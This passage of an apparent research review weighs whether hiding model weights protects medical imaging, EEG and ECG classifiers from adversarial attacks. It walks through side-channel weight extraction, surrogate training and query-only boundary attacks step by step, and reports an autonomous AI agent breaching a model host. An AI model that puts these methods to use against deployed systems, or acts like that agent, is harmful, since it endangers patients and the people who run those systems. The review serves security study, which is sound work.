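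The principle allows secrets, but Carlini and colleagues say that a good secret should generally be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. They give the example of a defence that adds one fixed random pattern to a model's outputs, which an attacker could recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. New random numbers for each input would qualify as a secret, because an attacker can't use old numbers to predict the next ones. But even fresh randomness may not help, as the random resizing defence showed.

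Leaked weights are harder to replace than a leaked encryption key. Generating a new key takes a fraction of a second, but new weights require another training run, after which the maker of a medical device would have to show again that the model is accurate and safe, then install it wherever the old one was in use. Replacing the weights might also give less protection than replacing a key. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks generally transfer best when the surrogate and the target share an architecture and training data, and a leaked model would usually share both with its replacement. The developer might therefore have to change the data or the architecture as well.

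Ordinary use also reveals some information about the weights, since every output depends on them. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that recovered the parameters of small, simple networks from queries alone. Those methods need very precise arithmetic and do not work on the larger networks that Qaiss and colleagues studied. But an attacker can train an imitation on the model's outputs, as Raj and colleagues did with medical imaging models.

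The comparison with ciphers is also limited because, according to NIST, cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. A neural network may fail even if its weights stay secret, unlike a cipher, which is expected to stay secure as long as its key is secret. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives a good reason not to depend on secret weights, but it does not show that attackers usually have them or that hiding them is useless.

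### How weights become known

The simplest way for an attacker to get a model's weights is through open release, as with the eye-imaging model RETFound and the public encoders that some private EEG models are built on. People inside an organisation can also copy its files or let others in. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that a few members of a private online chat had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group could use the model, but Fortune did not report that anyone had copied its weights.

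Outsiders may break into a company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 at the company, which hosts a large share of the world's public models. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and did not report any stolen weights. Companies also publish internal material by mistake. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a packaging error at Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but not model weights.

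A developer can copy a model's abilities by querying it at large scale and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six China-based companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A distilled model has its own weights, but an attacker could use it as a surrogate for the original.

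None of these incidents involved a medical product, and none is known to have exposed a model's weights. They show that well-funded companies lose control of valuable systems and files, which makes the theft of a medical model's weights plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how often such theft happens.

The remaining method is to extract the weights from a device that runs the model. This matters most for products that an attacker can take home, such as a BCI headset. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker runs known inputs and measures these variations. For each weight, the attacker then predicts the variations that different values would produce and keeps the value that best matches the measurements.

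*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that extracted weights from a small Nvidia computer meant for use inside other devices. The attackers needed physical access, knowledge of the architecture and control of the inputs, and they recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the specialised circuits that most modern networks use, and tested it on a network with only two layers. They also point out that some developers adapt a public base model by changing a small subset of its weights. An attacker who has the base model would need to extract only that subset.

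Whole networks are much harder to extract. Qaiss and colleagues simulated attacks under ideal, noise-free conditions and counted the measurements needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. An eight-layer network took 5,000 and an 11-layer one took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, an image network with 21 layers by their count. Recovering the key of AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than ten measurements. With realistic noise, even the first layer of a network required more than ten million measurements. The difficulty rose steeply with the number of layers and depended little on the number of weights. This pattern suggests that a shallow network for brain signals would be easier to extract than a deep imaging model.

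Recovering all of a model's exact weights under realistic conditions remains an unsolved problem, but an attacker may not need them. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes orders of magnitude fewer measurements than an exact one, and they suggest that it could serve as a surrogate for designing adversarial examples. In practice, an attacker's knowledge of the weights can therefore fall anywhere between none and complete.

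### Worst-case and likely-case tests

Bortsova and colleagues accept worst-case testing for public research. They summarise Carlini and colleagues' recommendations and criticise earlier medical studies for not following them. They knew of no published study on the robustness of medical imaging models that had stated an explicit threat model, and many had not tuned the size of the perturbation. Their own recommendations aim instead to estimate how a real system would fare against an attacker who is unlikely to know it completely, so they suggest likely-case tests for closed products and keeping the details of those tests private.

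A worst-case test measures how much damage any attacker could do within a given budget, while a likely-case test estimates how much damage a particular kind of attacker would probably do. The results can differ widely for the same type of system. Bortsova and colleagues cite white-box experiments in which medical models failed under far smaller perturbations than models for ordinary photographs, and the experimenters concluded that medical models were easier to attack. Bortsova and colleagues' own black-box tests suggested the opposite, but both findings can be correct.

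A developer choosing between two defences needs the worst-case test, because a weak attack could make a useless defence look better than a sound one. An insurer deciding whether to let a model approve payments also needs to know what a dishonest clinic could do with the access it has. That estimate stops being valid if the weights leak or somebody publishes a better transfer attack, and the insurer might not find out. A worst-case result does not depend on the weights staying secret, although a better white-box attack can still overturn it.

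The likelihood of an attack also affects how much protection is worthwhile, because some defences make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that any such loss may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors are not serious. In a diagnostic model, the loss of accuracy would affect ordinary patients even if no one ever attacked the model. A white-box test can measure how much protection the defence offers, but not whether that protection justifies the additional misdiagnoses.

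Even a thorough white-box test covers the worst case only within the limits its designers set. Those limits usually cap the size of the change to the input, which Carlini and colleagues call a "highly limited" description of real threats. They note that many researchers also assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can alter the model's input directly. This assumption overstates the danger if the attacker can only touch the electrodes. A test confined to tiny changes in pixel values understates the danger when a clinic can submit a different patient's scan.

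## The view that access to the data matters more than knowledge of the model

Some researchers who study working systems object that both earlier views focus on how well an attacker can choose a change to the model's input, and take for granted that the attacker can make one. They argue that most attackers never gain access to the input, and that those who do usually have an easier way to get what they want than computing a perturbation. If so, the weights are useful only to an attacker who has access to the data and no simpler option.

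### What attackers do to working systems

The best-known case for this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues at universities and companies including Meta and Norton. They stress that a deployed model is only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defences, for example, have four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught them, and the first layer stops anyone who sends rapid queries. A copy of the content model's weights would help only with the fourth layer.

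The group also looked for adversarial examples among real attacks, using the logs of a commercial detector whose image classifiers recognise phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples, and then studied those closely. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping images (20). Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone computed a gradient to make these pages, but they admit that only the attackers could say for certain.

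The sample may also have missed the most skilful attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a good adversarial example makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

In a 2021 competition, contestants without access to the model weights had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven hidden detectors would not flag them. They could see each detector's score. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and detailed knowledge of web pages, but took the full 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The number of queries, which most studies report, is therefore a poor measure of the time and skill an attack requires.

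### The access that practitioners describe

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who build AI systems how much access outsiders have to the systems' training data, models, inputs and outputs. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of the anonymous questionnaire, and 15.5% of them worked in healthcare.

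The most common arrangement, which 32.8% described, let third parties send queries and see the results but not obtain the model or its training data. The next most common, at 25.1%, gave them no access. Another 7.4% let third parties submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer.

Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for a white-box attack, with both the model and its inputs open to third parties. The share rose to 34.6% when Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement for access to the model, which supports the view that attackers without the weights are more common. However, the model was publicly available in 7.7% of cases, nearly twice the share that met the white-box conditions, which supports the data-access view. Outsiders apparently could not attack some of these systems even with the weights, because they had no way to submit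 an input, although missing answers may explain part of the gap.

The number of queries also varied widely:

| Queries open to a third party | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of these systems. Koga and Takemoto's attack on X-ray models, which could take a million queries, would be possible against at most 17%. Grosse and colleagues found that researchers mostly design attacks for the middle of this range, where the fewest real systems lie.

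These figures need care when applied to hospitals, because Grosse and colleagues had only about 42 healthcare respondents and did not report their answers separately. They also counted a company's employees and clients as insiders, not third parties. A hospital that buys an AI tool is a client, so the table does not cover a dishonest radiologist who uses the tool every day. The survey is therefore much more informative about strangers than about the people with the strongest motives for medical fraud.

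### Whether the attacker has an easier route

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask whether an attacker with a given level of access would bother with an adversarial example. They rate white-box attacks that use adversarial examples as impractical for most organisations, because someone who knows everything about a company's model and data probably has easier ways to do harm. In their medical example, an attacker alters a scan to change a cancer diagnosis. Getting into the system, changing the image and staying undetected would take far more work than editing the patient's record, which would have the same result.

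Raff and colleagues call attacks without the weights "realistic", since an attacker may need only the ordinary interface for submitting data. They base their ratings on judgement, not measured attack rates.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, then at Microsoft, reached a similar conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) after trying to break the company's own machine-learning systems, which had millions of users. They had full access to the systems. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. Evtimov and colleagues also observe that someone who can change the pixels sent to a cloud service can simply send a different picture.

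The argument can be put as a comparison of expected gains. For each way of committing a fraud, let

$$G = sB - c - dF$$

where B is the money gained if it works, s the chance that it works, c the cost of trying, d the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. The weights raise s for one route only, the adversarial example.

In an invented example, suppose a false diagnosis is worth $10,000 to a clinic and the penalty for being caught is $200,000. Writing a false report costs nothing and works 90% of the time. Perturbing the scan costs $2,000 and carries a 1% risk of discovery. The perturbation works 95% of the time if the clinic has the model's weights and 30% if it doesn't.

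| Chance that an audit catches a false report | Gain from a false report | Gain from a perturbed scan, with weights | Gain from a perturbed scan, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,000 | $5,500 | −$1,000 |
| 5% | −$1,000 | $5,500 | −$1,000 |

When audits are weak, the clinic writes a false report whether or not it has the weights. If audits improve enough to make the false report unprofitable, only a clinic with the weights can still profit from fraud. Better security elsewhere can therefore make the weights more important. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that if a company strengthens only its ordinary security, an adversarial example will eventually become the easiest attack left. They recommend that companies plan for more robust models in the long term.

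They use a similar calculation to decide when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model, none fools the robust one, and all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer errors only when

$$z < pA$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the acceptable loss of accuracy from using the robust model is 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss is less than a hundredth of a point. But an error caused by an attacker may do much more harm than an ordinary one. If it does a hundred times as much, the acceptable loss in the second case rises to about 0.9 points. The acceptable loss depends on p, the share of inputs that are attacks, which nobody has measured for a clinical model.

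### Easier routes in a hospital

Someone who can alter a scan before the model reads it may also be able to alter the report, the bill or the model's result. A radiologist who wants to justify an unnecessary procedure can write a false report, and staff who enter billing codes can enter false ones. An intruder in the image archive could delete scans or encrypt them for ransom. Raff and colleagues say that attacks on hospitals currently centre on ransomware because adversarial examples offer little benefit for the effort. Someone who controls the connection between the archive and an AI tool might change the returned result from "normal" to "abnormal" without altering the image.

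The same applies to brain-computer interfaces. Zhang and Wu's attacker, who can alter the signal just before it reaches the model, might also be able to replace the whole segment with a recording of a different imagined movement. An attacker who reached the controller could send the wheelchair a false command directly.

But access to one part of a hospital's systems doesn't always bring access to the rest. A radiographer may handle images all day without permission to edit reports or bills. A cloud company that analyzes scans may never see the patient's record, and a patient who photographs their own skin for an app controls only the photograph. These people may be able to alter only the image. Falsifying a report may also be easier than altering an image, but it won't change the model's output if an insurer runs its own model on submitted scans, as in the fraud scenarios of Finlayson and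 colleagues.

### When a subtle change would be the better choice

A small perturbation has its clearest advantage when a person also looks at the image. A radiologist might notice a crude alteration or a scan from another patient, but Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that radiologists may not be able to see an adversarial change at all. A reviewer who checks only whose scan it is will probably let the altered image through, but a radiologist who reads it independently may overrule the model. The attack is therefore most useful where people defer to the model, where the case is borderline, or where the model decides which scans a person sees first.

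Altering the scan is also harder to detect than falsifying the report when audits check records but not pixels. A false report may contradict the model's output, and an auditor who compares the two could notice. If an altered scan misleads the model, the output, the report and the bill can all agree. The fraud would be discovered only if someone had the image read again or compared the file with an untouched copy from the scanner. Even then, the clinic could say it had relied on the model in good faith, since models also make mistakes on unaltered scans.

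A serious counter-argument is that an attacker who only has to get past a busy radiologist may not need to keep the change to each pixel tiny. Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Gilmer and others, which found no realistic scenario in which an attacker needs the change to be imperceptible. Human readers are also not very reliable at catching more obvious changes. In an experiment that Murphy describes for the trade site Health Imaging, five radiologists' accuracy at telling real breast images from computer-altered ones ranged from 29% to 71%.

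### The record of real attacks

A web search in December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial example against a clinical model. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned article, says that an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England confirmed in May 2026 that someone had manipulated chest X-rays sent to an AI diagnostic system over about six weeks. This article alone isn't enough to establish that the attack happened, and the search was too limited to rule it out.

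Records of attacks on AI systems in general are also sparse. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" and got two and six results, respectively. In a 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, by Grosse and other researchers, combined earlier reports with new ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, many of which resulted from poor security practice. The published accounts often left out details of the company and the application, so the attackers' motives remained unclear.

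Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks, and found that several were the work of researchers. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that obtained $77 million. The thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate real people and pass facial recognition, and did not perturb an image.

### What the missing reports can and cannot show

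Few reports could mean that attacks are rare or that few are noticed. If each attack has a probability q of being discovered and made public, the chance of seeing no reports after n attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 50 attacks, that chance is almost zero if q is 20%, but about 60% if q is 1%. A lack of reports is therefore most informative where people are actively looking for attacks, as the phishing company's analysts were.

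Hospitals may be much closer to the second case. Diagnostic models make mistakes every day, and few clinics would have reason to examine the pixels of a misread scan. Abtahi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that a hospital would often take 6 to 12 months to discover that someone had corrupted a model's training data. They note that the resulting errors could resemble known inequalities in care, and that privacy rules make it harder to compare cases across patients and institutions. Their scenarios are hypothetical and the delays are expert estimates. Poisoning is also a different attack from perturbing a scan, and may be easier to detect, because a poisoned model repeats its error while a perturbed scan may produce only one wrong answer.

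It's also unclear how well the evidence from online crime applies to medicine. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but this comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others and isn't a separate finding. Its other reasons apply less well to hospitals. Measurements of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one without disturbing others or breaking the connection, while the pixels of a stored scan don't have this constraint.

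The attackers also differ. A phisher can send thousands of crude pages and profit if a few get through, so a cheap method that usually fails may be enough. A clinic committing fraud needs particular scans to produce particular answers, has its name on every claim and could lose its licence. It therefore has more reason than a phisher to pay for a reliable method that is hard to notice.

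## How much an attack on brain and heart signals loses without the weights

The three views rest on different assumptions about how much damage an attacker who can alter a signal could do without the model's weights. For brain signals, Zhang and Wu provide the fullest measurements. They attacked three kinds of network with the weights, then with only the training data, and finally with neither. Researchers studying heart signals have mostly examined a different method, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the target to improve an altered recording, without training a surrogate model.

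### EEG networks attacked with and without their weights

Zhang and Wu used three public sets of EEG recordings. The P300 set, the one with six flashing images, comes from eight people and is named after the rise in voltage that follows an image the person is looking out for. The error-related negativity (ERN) set contains 16 people's brain responses to feedback about errors. For the motor imagery set, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The three networks were EEGNet; DeepCNN, which is deeper and has many more weights; and ShallowCNN, a simpler version of DeepCNN.

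In their first tests, Zhang and Wu trained a separate model for each person on 80% of that person's epochs and attacked the remaining 20% with one-step FGSM. EEGNet classified 82% of the P300 epochs correctly. Random noise of the same size as the attack left accuracy at 82%, while the white-box attack cut it to 19%. In the grey-box attack, accuracy fell to 23% with another EEGNet as the surrogate and to 28% with a DeepCNN, but only to 68% with a ShallowCNN.

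The full results, in per cent of epochs classified correctly, were:

| Signal | Target | Clean | White-box | Grey-box, same architecture | Grey-box, the other two architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 82 | 19 | 23 | 28 and 68 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 84 | 20 | 31 | 39 and 71 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 82 | 19 | 32 | 64 and 68 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 77 | 24 | 43 | 54 and 70 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 72 | 35 | 53 | 59 and 67 |
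| ERN | ShallowCNN | 71 | 32 | 48 | 65 and 68 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67 | 16 | 23 | 36 and 47 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 53 | 26 | 37 | 36 and 51 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 75 | 17 | 23 | 56 and 61 |

Dividing the accuracy lost in a grey-box attack by the accuracy lost in the matching white-box attack gives a rough measure of how much of the effect remains without the weights. On average, attacks built on a surrogate with the target's architecture caused 74% of the white-box accuracy loss. Attacks built on surrogates with a different architecture caused 34%, and individual results ranged from 7% to 86%. Knowing the architecture therefore increased the damage more than also knowing the weights did.

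Zhang and Wu explain the weak P300 results by how the perturbations' energy was distributed over time and frequency. Perturbations designed on EEGNet had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds of the epoch. DeepCNN's were a little more scattered, while ShallowCNN's covered all times and frequencies almost evenly. An attack designed on ShallowCNN therefore probably perturbs many parts of the signal that EEGNet hardly uses. On motor imagery, however, ShallowCNN was a better surrogate than DeepCNN for attacking EEGNet, and it did slightly better against DeepCNN than a DeepCNN surrogate did.

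A headset that works for a new buyer without calibration would need a model trained on other people. Zhang and Wu simulated this situation by training on everyone except one person and testing on the person left out. Attacks built on surrogate models did 95% as much damage as white-box attacks when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and 65% as much when it had a different one. The target models were less accurate before the attack, at 45% to 70%, so there was less accuracy to lose. Networks trained on many people may resemble one another more than networks trained on a few hundred epochs from one person, but Zhang and Wu did not test this explanation.

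The white-box figures probably understate what an attacker with the weights could do, because one-step FGSM is a weak attack. In the cross-subject ERN results, an attack designed on DeepCNN cut EEGNet's accuracy to 33%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 39%, which is the kind of warning sign that Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for. A stronger white-box attack would make the weights look more valuable, although stronger transfer attacks now exist too.

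Some more recent EEG studies leave out the attacker who has neither the weights nor the training data. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) uses FGSM and PGD with full access to the model as a worst-case benchmark. *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024) covers white-box and grey-box attacks on networks that identify people by their EEG.

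### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Zhang and Wu's black-box attacker buys the BCI, records their own EEG, and notes the class that the device assigns to each epoch. The attacker then trains a surrogate using these classes as labels. Some labels may not match what the person was thinking, but this doesn't matter because the surrogate is meant to copy the target, including its mistakes.

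The attacker then shifts every epoch by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the surrogate's loss. This tends to move the epochs towards the surrogate's boundary between classes, where its predictions are most likely to differ from the target's. The attacker submits the shifted epochs to the BCI, adds them and their new labels to the training set, and retrains the surrogate. Each round doubles the size of the set. Zhang and Wu ran two rounds, so they made four times as many queries as they had starting epochs. For motor imagery, they started with 576 epochs from each of two people and made about 4,600 queries.

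The target models in this experiment learned from the pooled recordings of the larger group of volunteers, so their clean accuracy differs from that in the previous table:

| Signal | Target | Clean | Black-box, same architecture | Black-box, the other two architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 76 | 40 | 52 and 52 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 77 | 36 | 40 and 46 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 73 | 41 | 51 and 63 |
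| ERN | EEGNet | 77 | 31 | 49 and 72 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 77 | 30 | 31 and 70 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 75 | 47 | 40 and 45 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 56 | 24 | 26 and 30 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 52 | 45 | 44 and 44 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 62 | 44 | 51 and 54 |

For EEGNet on P300 data, balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 42% when the attack used the right architecture and to about 55% when it used either wrong one. Chance is 50%, so even the less successful attacks left the model little better than guessing. The results show that the method works without the weights or the training data, but Zhang and Wu did not report white-box attacks on these models, so we can't tell exactly how much less effective the attack is without the weights.

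The attack clearly failed in some cases. DeepCNN's accuracy on motor imagery fell only from 52% to about 44%, still above the 25% expected by chance, whichever surrogate the attacker used. On ERN data, attacks designed on ShallowCNN barely affected EEGNet and reduced DeepCNN's accuracy by only seven percentage points.

An attacker who can query the target can avoid some of these failures by training several surrogates, testing their adversarial examples on the purchased device, and keeping the surrogate that works best. The relevant figure is then the lowest in each row. These range from 24% to 44%, so only DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on motor imagery would keep much of their accuracy. An attacker who can't query has to guess which surrogate will work best, and could easily end up with the highest figure in the row.

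These targets are all neural networks, but Zhang and Wu also attacked a conventional method that won a BCI competition in 2015. It combines spatial filtering with a comparison of how the channels vary together. They averaged ten P300 epochs at a time, as some BCIs do to reduce noise. Attacks designed on the three networks lowered the conventional method's balanced accuracy from 89% to between 55% and 70%. When the attacker had EEGNet's weights and attacked the averaged signals directly, EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 97% to 3%. The conventional method may have weaknesses that these attacks did not exploit, since their perturbations were designed for the networks.

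### Getting more from each query

Because of the doubling, training a good surrogate takes many queries. Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this number through active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples whose labels would be most informative. Labeling a signal far from the boundary between two classes adds little information, because the surrogate usually classifies it correctly already.

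The method takes two signals from different classes and computes the signal halfway between them. It uses the surrogate to classify this midpoint, replaces whichever of the two signals has the same class with the midpoint, and repeats the process until the pair lies close together on either side of the surrogate's boundary. These steps run on the attacker's computer and require no queries to the target. The method then takes a step at right angles to the line between the two signals, so that successive examples do not cluster, and sends only the resulting signal to the target.

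With EEGNet as both target and surrogate on P300 data, the newer method did about as much damage with 3,000 queries as Zhang and Wu's method did with 6,200. Zhang and Wu's method roughly doubles its training set each round, so the reduction in queries amounts to skipping the last round.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the methods using only 400 labelled recordings followed by 400 synthetic queries. In their most favourable P300 example, the new method with a DeepCNN surrogate cut EEGNet's accuracy from 74% to 41%, while the older method cut it to 55%. The gap was much smaller in balanced accuracy, at 51% and 56%. Across all eight ways of choosing the attacker from the volunteers, balanced accuracy was 40% with the new method and 42% with the old one. The gains were larger when the surrogate and target had the same architecture. When both were EEGNet, balanced accuracy across the same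 eight choices was 42% with the new method and 48% with the old one.

The better queries did not make every surrogate more effective. On the small budget, attacks built on a ShallowCNN surrogate had almost no effect on EEGNet's P300 accuracy with either method. Attacks built on an EEGNet surrogate were slightly weaker against DeepCNN with the new method, which left DeepCNN's accuracy at 70%, compared with 66% for the old one.

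### Searching with the outputs alone

An attacker can also work without a surrogate by adjusting one recording until the target misclassifies it. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by testing one value at a time. This would take about 9,000 queries for the 9,000 values of a 30-second ECG, and the estimate would be out of date after the attacker's next step. According to *FP-ZOO*, a paper on image attacks, an early score-based method called ZOO could need hundreds of thousands of queries.

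Some BCIs output a number instead of a class, which gives an attacker information similar to a confidence score. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, studied models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time. An attacker might make a tired driver seem alert, so that the system never suggests a break. With access to the model, the researchers could raise the output by a chosen amount in about 99% of cases or more, while random noise of similar size never succeeded. Attacks also transferred between a simple linear model and a neural network in both directions. The researchers did not try to estimate gradients from queries, but that method would suit these models because even a tiny change in the input can visibly change the output.

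In label-only attacks, which NIST calls decision-based, the attacker has less information because the model returns only its predicted class. *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier* (Lam, Quan and colleagues, 2020) applied one such attack, the boundary attack, to an ECG model that distinguishes normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other abnormal rhythms and recordings too noisy to classify. To make the model call a normal trace atrial fibrillation, for example, the attacker starts from a real trace that the model already classifies as atrial fibrillation and gradually makes it resemble the normal one. At each stage, the attacker takes a random step that keeps the distance to the normal trace the same, then a small step towards that trace. The attacker keeps the change if the model still outputs "atrial fibrillation", and otherwise discards it and tries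 again.

The original boundary attack, designed for images, left jagged noise on the ECGs. Lam and colleagues smoothed each random step before applying it, which made the final trace look more natural. They attacked 120 pairs of recordings, ten for each combination of original and desired class, using an average of 31,564 queries per pair. Two physicians then classified the altered traces. In 118 of the 120 cases, they gave the altered trace the same class as the original, while the model gave it the class the attacker wanted.

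For comparison, Lam and colleagues ran a white-box attack from *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) on the same model and pairs. A slight change to a pixel's colour is hard to see, but the same numerical change can put a visible kink in a heart trace. The attack therefore penalises sudden differences between the changes to neighbouring points. In the tests reported in *ECGadv*, it produced the chosen wrong class 99.9% of the time. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace they saw the same class as its original, and thought instrument noise might have caused the small irregularities.

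| | White-box attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success, as judged by model and physicians | 100% | 98.3% |
| Average distance from the original | 28.5 | 10.9 |
| Average roughness of the change (lower is smoother) | 0.0204 | 0.0171 |
| Average queries per recording | Not applicable | 31,564 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 9,000 values. If each trace has a standard deviation of 1, its own size by the same measure is about 95, so the label-only attack, which did not use the weights, changed it by roughly 11%, and the white-box attack changed it by roughly 30%.

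An attacker who has the weights could still do at least as well, by starting with the gradient and then running the same boundary search on a private copy of the model for as long as they liked. Chen and colleagues' method was also designed mainly for smoothness rather than for finding the shortest distance. Still, the comparison shows that an attacker without the weights may lose almost nothing in success or appearance, given enough queries.

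With fewer queries, the attack leaves a larger change in the signal. A boundary attack starts from another patient's heart trace that already has the desired class, then moves it closer to the original signal. Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, measured how this distance shrinks. They attacked a different ECG network, with about 91% accuracy, using HopSkipJump, a more efficient relative of the boundary attack that estimates the best direction from many small random changes.

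| Query limit | Altered ECGs | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

At 2,500 and 5,000 queries, the typical altered trace had noticeable irregularities when compared with the original. At the two higher limits, a viewer could easily mistake the irregularities for ordinary noise. The best results looked almost identical to the originals. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and no cardiologist examined the traces. Each limit used a different random selection of ECGs, with only 19 at 10,000 queries, so the table shows a general trend and not the progress of individual attacks.

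Search methods for images have become more efficient. *Sign-OPT* (2020) needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier label-only methods, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that a successful query attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. If similar savings carried over to Lam and colleagues' target, 31,564 queries might fall to between 3,000 and 6,000. They may not carry over, because Nemoto and colleagues' method also improved on the boundary attack and still left visible changes at 5,000 queries.

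### Accept-or-reject systems

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, gave their attacker far fewer tries, 1,000 per run, against systems that use EEG in place of a password. Such a system compares a new recording with the user's stored template, then accepts or rejects it. The attacker has a stolen EEG recording, not necessarily the user's.

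On each try, the attacker chooses one of eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or blending in another recording. The choice balances what has worked so far against what remains untested. The attacker picks the kind *a* with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}}$$

where μ̂ₐ is the average reward from that kind of alteration, t is the number of tries so far, and Nₐ is how many of them used it. The second term is large for alterations that the attacker has seldom tried. Acceptance by the system contributes up to 70% of the reward, and keeping the change small contributes the other 30%.

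The results depended mainly on what people were doing during the recording. In two datasets where they watched rapidly changing images, the system accepted 10.3% and 11.1% of unaltered recordings from the wrong person, and the attack raised these rates to 13.5% and 16.2%. In two datasets of imagined movement, the attack gave no advantage. When people rested, the system accepted 81% to 90% of unaltered recordings from the wrong person, and altering the recordings reduced the attacker's chances slightly.

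A system can be unsafe even if an attack adds little to the chance of success per try. If the system wrongly accepts 10% of recordings and the tries are independent, someone with 20 unaltered recordings has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. Raising the acceptance rate to 13.5% increases that chance to about 94%. Limiting the number of tries would matter much more here than hiding the model.

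The experiment is also a limited test of label-only attacks on EEG. The attacker learns which kind of alteration tends to work but, unlike in the boundary attack, does not refine a single forgery step by step. Tapal and Bagley also tried two attacks that train a network to generate the alterations, one of them using a surrogate. Against the main system, these did worse than the simple search on the image-watching data. A different classifier accepted 19% to 20% of their forgeries, compared with about 1% of those from the search. The study included no white-box attack for comparison, so the loss from not having the model is unknown.

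### Which devices allow so many queries

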